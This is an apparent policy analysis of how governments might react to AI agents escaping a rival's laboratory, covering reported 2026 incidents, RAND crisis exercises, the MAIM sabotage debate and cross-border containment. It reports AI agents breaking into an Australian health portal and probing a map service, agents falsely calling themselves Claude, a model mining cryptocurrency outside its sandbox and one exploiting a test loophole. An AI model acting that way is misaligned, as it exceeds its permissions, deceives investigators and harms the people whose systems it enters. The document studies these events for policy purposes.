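The commercial argument was more persuasive. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) summarises a Reuters report about fears that American guardrails would drive customers to Chinese companies, though no such loss has been measured so far. Chinese state media increasingly present open models as an answer to what they call an American-led "AI Iron Curtain".

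Americans also used the episode for their own purposes. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without difficulty. "We're only making ourselves less competitive," he complained. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, argued that such models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". In its own disclosure, the company was more careful and said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

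Chinese propaganda about weak American defences could therefore draw on what prominent Americans were already saying. It is hard to measure how much Beijing added, because many of the same headlines would have appeared even if Chinese state media had ignored the attack.

### Australia's position

The accidents affected Australia more directly than China. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into an Australian government data portal, The Straits Times reports. The portal belonged to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Australia is a treaty ally of the United States and shares intelligence with it, so Australian officials could ask for technical details without the request looking like an attempt to steal a model.

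In the illustrative model, Australia would suffer more spillover than China and have almost no wish to see the United States lose ground, so it should be more willing to help if it had something useful to offer. But even a friendly government would want to know why nobody had warned it before agents entered a health portal, so the Chinese ministry's complaint about late disclosure is weak evidence of hostility. *Beijing Review*'s false claim of credit is better evidence of rivalry, because an ally would gain little from such a claim.

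### A Chinese accident with no American reaction

The closest Chinese equivalent is the fleet of agents linked to Tencent, reported in October by the Swarmchasers, a group of researchers who had mostly met at a San Francisco hackathon. According to The Straits Times' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), the agents tried 2,818 times between 28 September and 8 October to get information from Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's competitor Alibaba. One of their questions was which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use.

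Most of the attempts failed, and the researchers found no evidence that the agents had entered private systems. On 16 October, two days after the researchers published, Tencent said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models and was strengthening its controls. This seems to be the first time a major Chinese company has admitted that its agents went beyond what it intended.

The US government has made no known public comment on the case, and it had little reason to, since the agents were bothering a Chinese map service. The closest thing to an American reaction was the researchers' report, which gave Tencent a reason to fix the problem. This was a small act of help that involved no government.

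When the researchers contacted the agents, some claimed to be Anthropic's model Claude. An investigator who believed them would have blamed an American company for a Chinese accident. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports that the researchers doubted the claim after analysing the agents' writing. They thought it more plausible that Tencent had given the agents standard instructions to call themselves "Claude Code". *The New York Times* raised a less likely possibility, that Tencent was evaluating models trained on Claude's answers. Washington accuses Chinese developers of training models this way.

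Other known Chinese cases were smaller or happened in tests. In March, developers affiliated with Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without authorisation and was trying to mine cryptocurrency, according to *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026). The Korea Times reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, exploited a loophole in its test environment during a security evaluation by an American firm.

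Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found no evidence that Chinese agents had independently escaped to the wider internet. In its report, which The Straits Times published as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, warns that Chinese accidents might go unreported. Chinese companies also face less public scrutiny than American ones. The Tencent case supports his concern, since outsiders found it first.

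So far, nearly all the evidence concerns Chinese reactions to American accidents. It gives no reason to expect Washington to be more or less generous than Beijing has been if a Chinese laboratory lost control of its agents.

### How far the evidence goes

China had almost nothing at stake. The reported damage was limited, no Chinese victim has come forward, and OpenAI has not reported losing the weights of the AI model responsible. China's public behaviour fits the illustrative model's prediction for a government with so little at stake. But China could have published the same articles whether it would help in a real disaster or steal the AI model.

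The articles also reveal little about what Chinese intelligence did. American prosecutors have alleged that hackers they charged in 2020 worked partly for the Ministry of State Security, which advised the public about rogue agents in September. There is no public evidence that the ministry's officers looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's security that summer, but if they did, they wouldn't have made it public, and OpenAI might not know.

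The evidence is better on diplomacy. Beijing agreed to the incident channel in September despite weeks of Chinese criticism. Some of that criticism may have been preparation for the talks, since ChinaTalk interpreted one harsh commentary in state media before the summit as an attempt to set the tone on AI safety. Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom the newsletter cites, argues that China will take meaningful action only once it sees AI safety as a problem at home, and compares this with its climate policy a decade ago. The 2026 accidents mainly embarrassed American companies, so they couldn't test his argument the way an accident that shut down Chinese hospitals could.

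## Could an accident be answered with an attack?

A state could answer a rival's AI accident with an attack if it mistook the accident for a deliberate strike, or if it decided that force was the best way to stop the system. No government is known to have attacked for either reason. The evidence comes from older cyber incidents, simulated crises and a dispute among strategists about sabotaging dangerous AI projects.

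### Mistaking an accident for an attack

Investigators of a cyberattack usually start by tracing the traffic to a server, finding out who rented it and comparing the intruder's tools and habits with those of known groups. To work out who gave the orders and why, they often need intercepted messages or informants, because they can seldom infer a motive from code.

When AI agents escape, nobody has ordered the intrusion, but that is hard to prove. The best evidence would be the laboratory's logs, which should record what task the agents had and when they departed from it. The responding state can't read the logs unless the origin state hands them over, and even then it may suspect that somebody has edited them.

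Governments have suspected the wrong party before. In February 1998, intruders broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic passed through the United Arab Emirates, and senior officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two Californian teenagers and an Israeli who had coached them. The United States did not attack Iraq over the intrusions, but officials might have been less patient if people had died.

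AI agents make this mistake more likely, because governments want to use them for hacking too. Trump's cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to use AI agents for "network defense and disruption" (quoted in Kraprayoon and Ee, *When AI runs the operations*). In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. An analyst who finds AI agents in a power company's network therefore has good reason to suspect a foreign government. Identifying the model wouldn't show who was responsible, since the Chinese group used an American model.

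Hackers also plant false clues. Those who disrupted computers at the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea left code resembling North Korean malware, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. AI agents can mislead investigators without anybody planning it, as agents linked to Tencent did when they claimed to be Claude.

A state could also call its own attack an accident. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It looked like criminal ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. Eight months later, the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied it. A government that attacked with AI agents would have a better excuse, because laboratories do lose control of their agents. Attackers will use that excuse if other states accept it too readily, but if states never accept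 it, a government that has had a real accident has less reason to admit it. Handing over logs and helping victims remove the agents would be more convincing than a denial, since an attacker would not want to do either.

An accident and an attack can also overlap. A military unit might send agents against one foreign network and then lose control of them as they spread to others. Only the first intrusion would be deliberate, but the origin state would have to admit to that attack to explain the accident.

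Even good evidence of an accident can leave considerable doubt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts initially think a large intrusion is nine times as likely to be a state's attack as an accident. They then find evidence that is ten times as likely after an accident as after an attack, such as agents inside a hospital network trying to finish a laboratory's test. The probability of a deliberate attack falls from 90 percent to about 47 percent. If leaders think that trusting an attacker would be just as bad as mobilising against an innocent rival, they should narrowly prefer to treat the event as an accident. If they think that trusting an attacker would be twice as bad, they should mobilise whenever the probability of an attack is above 33 percent, so two governments could read the same evidence correctly and still respond in opposite ways.

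### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how American officials and analysts might handle this uncertainty. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the same exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation.

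Each session had between 11 and 14 players, for a total of 50. Seven were current or former senior government leaders, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between sessions. Nine of the 12 players in the third session were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth had worked in government.

The scenario opened with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there were reports of similar attacks in other countries. The players didn't know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. They hadn't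 communicated with anyone, and nobody knew their goals.

All four groups spent part of the first half arguing over who was behind the attack, because their advice depended on it. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

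The players thought choosing one of these responses would rule out the others. The United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan to pre-empt China while asking Beijing for close cooperation against the agents. Players also moved towards more aggressive and disruptive measures because they feared further attacks. In a real accident, the agents might well still be attacking while officials argued about who had sent them.

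Players proposed some measures that made sense whoever was to blame: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. None of these requires a decision about China, so they could buy time for investigators. The players also wanted a quick way to find out whether an attack by AI agents was accidental or intentional.

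Once players knew that the agents were acting on their own, all four groups considered international cooperation, including with China, vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing that both sides had set up and got used to beforehand. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 could become one. But players were also very worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter this. These aims conflict, because warships sent to discourage Chinese opportunism might look to Beijing like an attempt to exploit the accident. One group added that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials might not be able to trust a call from Beijing even if it got through.

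The exercise is better evidence about American officials and analysts than about how rivals would treat each other. Nobody played China, so the players had to imagine how Beijing would react to a call or a mobilisation. The agents didn't come from a known Chinese laboratory, so nobody had to decide whether to rescue a rival from its own mistake or steal its model. The harm was worldwide, so countries could protect themselves by cooperating. The players learned the cause for certain after a week, but a real government might never get such clear confirmation. RAND does not report how many players favoured each response.

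Even so, mobilising would conflict with cooperating regardless of these details. The conflict would probably be worse if a Chinese laboratory were at fault, because the evidence for an accident and the evidence for an attack would then point to the same country.

### Other simulated crises

Another RAND exercise shows that beliefs about AI can matter as much as beliefs about the culprit. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which China launched a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year. An American company then claimed to have built it already and asked the government for support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing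 to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

That scenario didn't involve an accident, but an accident would set off the same argument. An adviser who already feared uncontrolled AI would see the escape of a Chinese AI as a reason to cooperate, while one who mainly feared Chinese power might see it as a chance to pull ahead. Players who expected whoever got there first to gain a lasting advantage also favoured aggressive measures that would bypass the government's normal procedures. After an accident, those procedures might be the only thing giving investigators time to correct a wrong first guess.

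*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where blame is harder to assign. In the scenario, which was used in ten exercises with 119 participants, people misuse AI models to design a virus that then escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. A government could call this a crime if it wanted to punish somebody, or an accident if it wanted help.

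Allied governments may have trouble getting the facts too. RAND's European arm ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials acted as a cabinet during an AI crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that international negotiations were too slow to help and that governments relied on whatever the developer chose to share. An American laboratory would presumably share less with the Chinese government than with the German government.

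In the game Intelligence Rising, players run competing governments and AI companies and decide what to build, what to spend on safety and how to treat each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports what facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Players who were behind tended to attack the leader as the race neared its end, and talks that began late usually failed. A rival's poor safety record could also provoke a physical attack.

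This is the closest the games come to an accident answered with force, though the players were reacting to the danger of an accident, not one that had already happened. It is also weak evidence of how often states would attack, because the game is about a race that can end in catastrophe, so players expect something dramatic, and they lose nothing by starting a war. The failure of late talks is easier to believe because the European officials had the same problem in a different exercise.

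### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state might also use force even if it believed that its rival meant no harm. A version of this argument appears in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The paper claims that states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to dominate them or escape control. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

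The argument begins with the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research. Thousands of copies of an AI researcher could then design their successors day and night. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. If the state that started this process kept control, it might develop weapons its rivals couldn't match. Hendrycks and his colleagues consider losing control "highly likely and the default" if the state rushes ahead with today's safeguards. A rival would therefore have reason to fear both the project's success and its failure.

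They then argue that a rival could respond with sabotage. The largest data centres are easy to find and hard to protect from missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. Hackers or blackmailed insiders could corrupt the training data or damage the chips. Each state knows this, so it should expect sabotage if it races ahead, and therefore hold back. The three think states are already in this situation, without a treaty, but they propose measures to make it more stable.

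They also set out an escalation ladder, a list of hostile acts in order of severity. It starts with spying, moves through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres, and ends with attacks on targets unrelated to AI. If states made the ladder public, each would know what to expect from the others and be less likely to mistake a limited act for the start of a war.

The ladder mixes containment with exploitation. It lists stealing model weights alongside covert attacks on training, although stealing a model doesn't disable it. A state that escalated for the sake of safety could end up with a copy of its rival's best model.

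In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney breaks the theory into three claims, using China as the state that feels threatened. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. Delaney notes that the roles could be reversed, and that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage because it can't compete in AI.

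These are one researcher's judgments, but they show how a theory can seem plausible at every step and still probably be wrong overall. They also concern a government that expects a rival to overtake it. A government reacting to an accident might attack for a different reason, with less time to think.

### Visibility, red lines and escalation

Critics doubt that rivals could see enough to carry out such threats sensibly. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) reports that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND worry that a government with poor intelligence would attack too early. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks that rivals may instead fail to notice what is happening, or notice and not understand what it means. Delaney points out that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that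 current methods will lead to superintelligence, so China might be caught by surprise.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their theory. They add that intelligence services need little excuse to spy on foreign laboratories, and that inspections could eventually supplement the spying. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but a government would still have to act during an accident on whatever information it had at the time.

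The second dispute is over red lines, the thresholds that would trigger an attack. Unlike a nuclear strike, which is unmistakable, the automation of AI research can increase gradually, with no single step that justifies a response. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone had time to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months or years, and that a vague threshold can still deter. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down its power grid.

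Ambiguity works less well for accidents. A government can stay away from a vague line by being careful, but a laboratory that has lost control of its agents can't choose whether they cross it. The laboratory's government would want to know at once whether the rival regards the escape as grounds for an attack, and a rival that has been deliberately vague can't reassure it quickly.

Escalation is the most serious objection. Mowshowitz suspects that an attack on several data centres would lead to full-scale war. He also thinks governments would hesitate to attack, because preventive strikes have been rare even when they made strategic sense. Nobody used enough force to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Rehman and colleagues, as Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They also see little reason for the threatened state to give in,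 since stopping its project would leave it about as badly off as having the project destroyed.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that trying to dominate everyone else is the real aggression, and that resisting it is self-defence. They argue that sabotage would begin with small steps, which would warn the other side and leave room for talks. Even a rival determined to continue would have to divert money from research to protection.

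The self-defence argument is stronger against a deliberate bid for power than against an accident. After an accident, the origin state is also a victim, and its government can truthfully say that it wants the AI contained as much as the attacker does. An attack aimed at the AI would still hit the state's territory, and its public would see foreign missiles or blackouts before any evidence about the AI.

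### Would sabotage work after an escape?

Sabotage makes the most sense while the system still depends on the laboratory's data centre. But in most such cases the laboratory could switch the system off itself, so a foreign attack would add nothing. An attack would matter only if the origin state couldn't or wouldn't act, perhaps because its leaders didn't believe the warnings or because too many hospitals and banks depended on the same machines.

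Once the agents have copied the weights elsewhere, most of the ladder loses its value for containment.

| Action | The system runs only in the laboratory | Copies run elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | May show how serious the accident is | May show where the copies are |
| Stealing the weights | Creates another copy | Creates another copy, but may help analysts recognise the others |
| Covertly disrupting training | Does little to a finished model | Does little to a finished model |
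| Cyberattack on the data centre or its power supply | May stop the system | Removes some copies and hampers the engineers |
| Missile strike on the data centre | Probably stops the system, at the risk of war | Leaves other copies running and may destroy the records |
| Threats against other targets | May force a shutdown | Cannot force a shutdown that the origin state is unable to carry out |

An escaped model might have 1,000 copies running at the laboratory and 200 elsewhere. If a strike destroyed the 1,000 and the other 200 doubled in number every day, there would be 1,200 again in about two and a half days. The strike would gain at most that much time, and it could easily delay containment by longer if it killed the people who understood the model or cut off their access to its logs.

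Threats have a similar limit, because they can only give the other side a reason to do something it is able to do, such as halt a training run. A government whose AI agents are on rented servers in 12 countries can't recall them, however frightened it is. It could still hand over information under pressure, but a polite request might get it sooner.

*Superintelligence Strategy* concedes that after one sufficiently powerful system escapes, "there may be no wrestling back control". MAIM is a theory about preventing that moment. It has much less to offer afterwards, except as a reason to attack the same laboratory before it can have another accident. A rival with that aim could wait until the agents were gone, when it would have better evidence that the project was dangerous and an attack would no longer interfere with containment.

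The threat of sabotage could by itself make accidents harder to contain. If a laboratory expects an attack when it admits losing control of an AI, both it and its government have a strong reason to keep quiet. Hendrycks and his colleagues want more transparency between rivals, but a state is unlikely to report an accident promptly to a rival that has threatened to punish it for having one.

Secret sabotage would make attribution even harder. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence works without identifying the saboteur, because fear of sabotage is enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the unpredictability of training as useful cover, since engineers may take an attack for an ordinary fault. But if states did sabotage each other's AI projects, engineers would have reason to suspect it behind every serious fault. A laboratory that lost control of a model might blame a foreign power for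 corrupting it, perhaps correctly. Its government could then retaliate for an accident its own engineers had caused, or the saboteur could end up fighting agents it had helped to set loose.

Sabotage tools can escape too. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, had spread to about 100,000 computers by September 2010. It did little harm outside its target because its makers had written it to attack only a particular industrial set-up. A tool for hunting AI agents across unfamiliar networks would have to work against a broader range of targets, so mistakes would be more likely.

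MAIM also gives states a reason to keep their defences imperfect. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers this standoff to an American race should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see into each other's projects and disrupt them without missiles. In the illustrative model of a state's choice, however, weak security makes a rival less likely to help, because it raises the gain from theft. Combining strong protection for the weights with inspections would probably avoid some of this conflict, but the inspectors would have to learn whether a project was dangerous without learning how to copy it.

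### Telling containment from exploitation

Britain has used force to contain another country's accident without starting a conflict. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker carrying about 120,000 tons of crude oil, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. After attempts to save the ship failed and it broke up, British aircraft bombed it for several days to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested.

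Governments then agreed on a treaty in 1969 that lets a coastal state act against a damaged ship on the high seas if the state faces a grave and imminent danger of pollution. The state must first consult the country where the ship is registered, unless there is no time. Its response must be in proportion to the danger and stop once the danger has passed, and it must pay compensation if it goes too far. The treaty doesn't cover warships.

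Britain had an easier case than a state facing escaped AI agents. The tanker was already a wreck, it wasn't on anyone's territory, and all Britain gained from bombing it was cleaner beaches. An AI data centre would be on the rival's soil and might be worth billions of dollars. But an origin state could still use the treaty's conditions to help work out why a rival has attacked its machines.

The choice of targets would be the clearest sign of a rival's intent. A rival that shuts down only the servers where the agents are running is probably trying to contain them. If it also disables a second laboratory uninvolved in the escape, it probably wants a lead in AI. Warning also matters, because an hour's notice before a shutdown lets the laboratory save its logs and move its engineers to other work, though it could also give adversarial agents time to react if they were reading the messages.

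Theft is harder to detect. A server can look the same whether an intruder only deleted a model or copied it first. Copying a one-terabyte model over a one-gigabit connection takes more than two hours, so engineers might notice the traffic on an ordinary day. During an escape they might not, because the agents could be copying the same weights. The thief could also take a copy from a server in a third country that the laboratory couldn't monitor.

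The origin state would also watch the rival's armed forces and laboratories. The players in Robot Insurgency associated mobilisation near Taiwan with blaming China, and Chinese officials who saw it would probably draw a similar conclusion. A rival that paused similar AI work at home would make its concern about safety more believable, because it would be giving something up. If it accelerated that work, its claim to be acting for everyone's safety would be hard to accept, even if the attack had helped.

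None of these signs is conclusive, and a state can contain an accident and profit from it in the same operation. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions a joint off-switch that would let several states together shut a project down. For accidents, governments could adopt a more limited version, agreeing beforehand which machines each could disable, after what warning, and with whose engineers watching. The origin state could then compare what its rival did with the agreed list, but it would still have to trust the rival not to use that list to choose targets for an attack.

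## What help could a rival give, and would it be accepted?

A rival could warn the origin state, block the escaped agents' traffic and shut down machines on its own territory. The origin state would probably welcome this help if asking for it didn't reveal too much. It would be much less willing to let the rival's specialists examine the model, and governments sometimes refuse foreign help simply to look capable.

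### Six forms of help

The table runs from the least revealing form of help to the most revealing.

| Help | Who would act | What it could reveal | How a state could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Cyber-response teams, foreign ministries | How the sender noticed the agents | Raising a false alarm |
| Technical signs | Cyber agencies, security companies | Software flaws the agents use | Attacking others through the same flaws |
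| Blocking traffic or accounts | Network operators, cloud companies, banks | Where the agents operate and how they pay | Cutting off critics or competitors |
| Shutting down computers | Data-centre owners, police | What is stored on the machines | Keeping a copy of the weights |
| Analysing behaviour | Government testing bodies, laboratories | What the model can do | Building better hacking agents |
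| Direct access to the model | Specialists at the laboratory | Weights, training methods, security | Theft, or planting a hidden way back in |

A warning can be as short as a time, a server address and a description of what happened there. But if Chinese analysts spotted an American AI's escape because they were spying on the laboratory, such a detailed warning would help the Americans block the spying. Beijing might instead send a vague warning, which would be harder to believe, or let a Chinese security company pass on the details as its own discovery.

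Technical signs of the agents let other people find them for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body founded by four American AI companies, already runs a channel for sharing exploitable flaws in models, signs of threats against them and dangerous capabilities. Sharing flaws is awkward between rivals because, until everyone has fixed them, a description of how the agents break in could also be used to break in.

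Microsoft has faced this problem with China. It gives trusted security companies, some of them Chinese, details of flaws in its software shortly before it publishes the fixes. In July 2025, after Chinese hackers broke into SharePoint servers around the world, Microsoft investigated whether one of these companies had leaked the details. Chinese law requires companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. Microsoft then stopped sending working attack code to companies in countries with such laws and gave them a written description instead. In an AI accident, a government could similarly describe how the agents behave but withhold their tools.

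Such descriptions are easier to use if both sides already know what to look for. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, members of an American delegation describe showing audiences in Shanghai and Beijing a method for detecting early signs of loss of control. The method comes from intelligence work, but explaining it in general terms reveals nothing about any particular laboratory.

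Chinese and American organisations have worked together to block a dangerous program before. The Conficker worm, which appeared in late 2008, infected millions of computers and looked for instructions at hundreds of new web addresses a day. Engineers worked out the addresses in advance and registered or blocked them so that the worm's operators couldn't use them. Microsoft, other American companies and China's official registry of internet addresses all took part. But Conficker stayed on many of the computers for years. Agents that carry their own copy of the weights would be harder to disable this way, because they don't need instructions from anyone.

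The responding state can then deny the escaped system computing power, which is one of Gruetzemacher's containment steps. A government can do this on its own territory without the origin state's consent, and it is the most valuable help a rival could give that the origin state can't refuse. However, it only works on machines that somebody has found. Vermeer, a RAND researcher, examined more drastic measures that don't require finding each copy, including shutting down the global internet, using specialised AI against the escaped system, and damaging electronics with the pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth. He found serious limits and risks in all of them. The pulse might not work, since nobody knows how well the relevant equipment is shielded, and it could start a nuclear war.

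Analysis can help predict what the agents will do next. The rival's specialists could study logs from their own networks, or a captured copy running on an isolated machine, without asking the laboratory for anything. But sharing their findings would expose some of their methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities during a test can also make the model more useful afterwards. Its example is telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a simple instruction and improved results on many tasks.

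Direct access to the model would let the rival's specialists test ways of stopping it before anyone tried them on the escaped copies. Few people propose such access. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want access to American models kept out of the talks. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* argues that the two governments can cooperate on testing without sharing weights or source code. The laboratory could get part of the benefit by running tests written by the rival's specialists and sending back only the results.

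### Why the origin state might refuse or stay silent

A specialist from the rival state who helps secure a laboratory has to learn how its security works, and keeps that knowledge afterwards. The origin state can't reliably tell whether the specialist also reports to an intelligence service. Even one who doesn't would have to answer their own government's questions after returning home.

Governments have accepted goods from rivals while turning away their people. In May 2008 a cyclone left about 138,000 people dead or missing in Myanmar. The ruling junta had accused Washington of backing its opponents, and at first it refused some offers of aid, as Jamieson recounts in *Strategic Compassion*. It later let American military planes land supplies in Yangon, but it never let the US Navy ships waiting offshore deliver theirs. A government with an AI accident could likewise accept a rival's logs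 and lists of infected servers while keeping the rival's engineers out.

Fear of blame is another reason for a government to say nothing. When a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor fell on northern Canada in January 1978, a treaty already made the launching state liable for damage on the ground, whether or not it was at fault. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. No such treaty covers escaped AI agents, so a government that admitted to an accident would be accepting blame without knowing whether it would owe millions or billions.

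An authoritarian government may also worry about how its own citizens will react. *Humanitarian Nationalism During Autocratic Disaster Governance*, a study of Turkey's response to an earthquake, observes that such governments often suppress information after a disaster. They resist outside aid partly because its arrival shows people that the state can't cope alone.

### What disaster aid shows about refusal

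Governments often refuse help. *The effects of rejecting aid on recipients' reputations* (Carnegie and Dolan, 2020) found that governments rejected aid in 32 of 66 natural disasters between 2004 and 2012 that each killed more than 300 people.

They explain this with a signalling model, in which other countries can't see directly whether a government can manage a disaster. A capable government refuses aid because it would gain little and have to deal with the added bureaucracy. A less capable government may also refuse, to look stronger, but it then loses the aid and has to hide its failures. Bluffing makes sense only if others find it believable, the government cares a lot about status, and it can manage without the aid. The model therefore predicts more refusals from countries with greater resources, and the disaster data show this pattern. Countries with stronger armed forces also refused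 more often.

To test whether refusing aid improves a country's image, Carnegie and Dolan ran an online survey experiment with 756 people in May 2016. Everyone read about an earthquake that struck India in 2005, but only some were told that India had said it didn't need international aid. Those people rated India's status just over 3 points higher on a 100-point scale than the others did. They were also more confident that India could handle the disaster, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale.

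The effect was small, and it disappeared when the researchers described an imaginary country instead of India, and again when they asked Indians, who presumably knew more about how their government had performed. The experiment also compared people told that India had refused aid with people told nothing about aid, so it can't show how much status India would have lost by accepting.

Travis Nelson's earlier study, *Rejecting the gift horse* (2010), had broadly similar findings. It covers every refusal of disaster aid he could identify between 1982 and 2006. Poorer states refused less often, but need alone did not explain governments' decisions.

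Leaders may overestimate the political danger of accepting a rival's help. *Voter reaction to the government's refusal of natural disaster assistance* reports survey experiments in Turkey and India in which accepting foreign help improved people's opinion of the government's performance. The improvement came entirely from opposition voters, since the government's supporters backed it either way. Which country offered the help made little difference. These results are encouraging for a leader considering a rival's offer, but disaster relief doesn't raise the same fears as letting foreign engineers into an AI laboratory.

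The United States and China are both rich, well armed and concerned about status, so Carnegie and Dolan would expect countries like them to refuse help. Their record is mixed. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the United States accepted relief supplies from China but not Cuba's offer of more than 1,500 doctors. China at first declined foreign rescue teams after the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, but within days it admitted several and let US Air Force planes deliver supplies. In both disasters, the country could accept help without letting a rival near anything secret. The *Kursk* showed how badly a leader can be damaged by accepting help slowly.

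A government's motive to look self-sufficient should also weaken as an AI accident grows. It can claim to have an earthquake under control while foreign reporters are looking elsewhere, but it can't claim this for long about AI agents that are breaking into hospital computers in other countries. Refusal is therefore most tempting in the first hours, when few people know about the accident and a rival's help could achieve the most.

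### A request to shut down data centres

Suppose copies of an escaped American model are running on 40 rented servers in three Chinese data centres. The centres hold 60,000 servers altogether, and hospitals and payment companies depend on them. Washington asks Beijing to switch off all three at once.

Beijing would first need evidence that the copies are there. Washington could send the addresses of the 40 servers and the times when the agents rented them, which the owners could check against their records. It could also send a hash of the weights file, a short string of characters that software calculates from the file and that can't be used to reconstruct it. If a Chinese technician calculates the same hash from a file on one of the servers, the two files are almost certainly identical. If the agents have changed even one number in their copy, the hashes won't match, so a mismatch wouldn't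 prove that Washington was wrong. The laboratory could then supply some unusual questions and the answers its model tends to give, but somebody in China would have to put those questions to the escaped model.

Washington would have to share some of the laboratory's logs to prove that the copies were out of control, because finding them would not prove it. Beijing would also want to see the United States shutting down infected machines at home and to know why isolating 40 servers wouldn't be enough.

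Even with this evidence, the request could be a trick. The data centres might also be training China's best models, in which case the shutdown would set back Chinese AI. American intelligence could have put the copies there itself to create a pretext. It could also watch Beijing's response to learn who can close a data centre, how long that takes and which services fail. Washington could reduce these suspicions by sending the same request to every country where the agents have appeared, since a trick aimed at China would probably not need to include Germany and Brazil.

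It could also ask for less, since a narrow request needs much less trust than a broad one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ignoring an honest request would do China 100 units of harm, and that closing all three centres would prevent all of it but do 60 units of harm itself. If Beijing couldn't isolate the 40 servers, it should close the centres only if it thought the request more than 60 percent likely to be honest. Now suppose it could isolate the servers, and that this would do 1 unit of harm and prevent half of the 100. That is worth doing if the chance of an honest request is above 2 percent. Closing the centres as well would never be worthwhile, because it would do another 59 units of harm and prevent at most another 50. It would be worthwhile only in a worse accident. If ignoring an honest request would do 1,000 units of harm, closing the centres would be the better choice once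 Beijing thought the request about 12 percent likely to be honest.

The servers also have to be isolated all at once, or the agents on the remaining machines may notice and move. The two governments would then disagree about what to do with the isolated machines. Chinese investigators would want to keep them as evidence, perhaps for a claim against the laboratory. Washington would want them wiped, because each one may hold a working copy of one of America's most valuable models. Even after a wipe, Washington couldn't be sure that nobody had copied the weights first.

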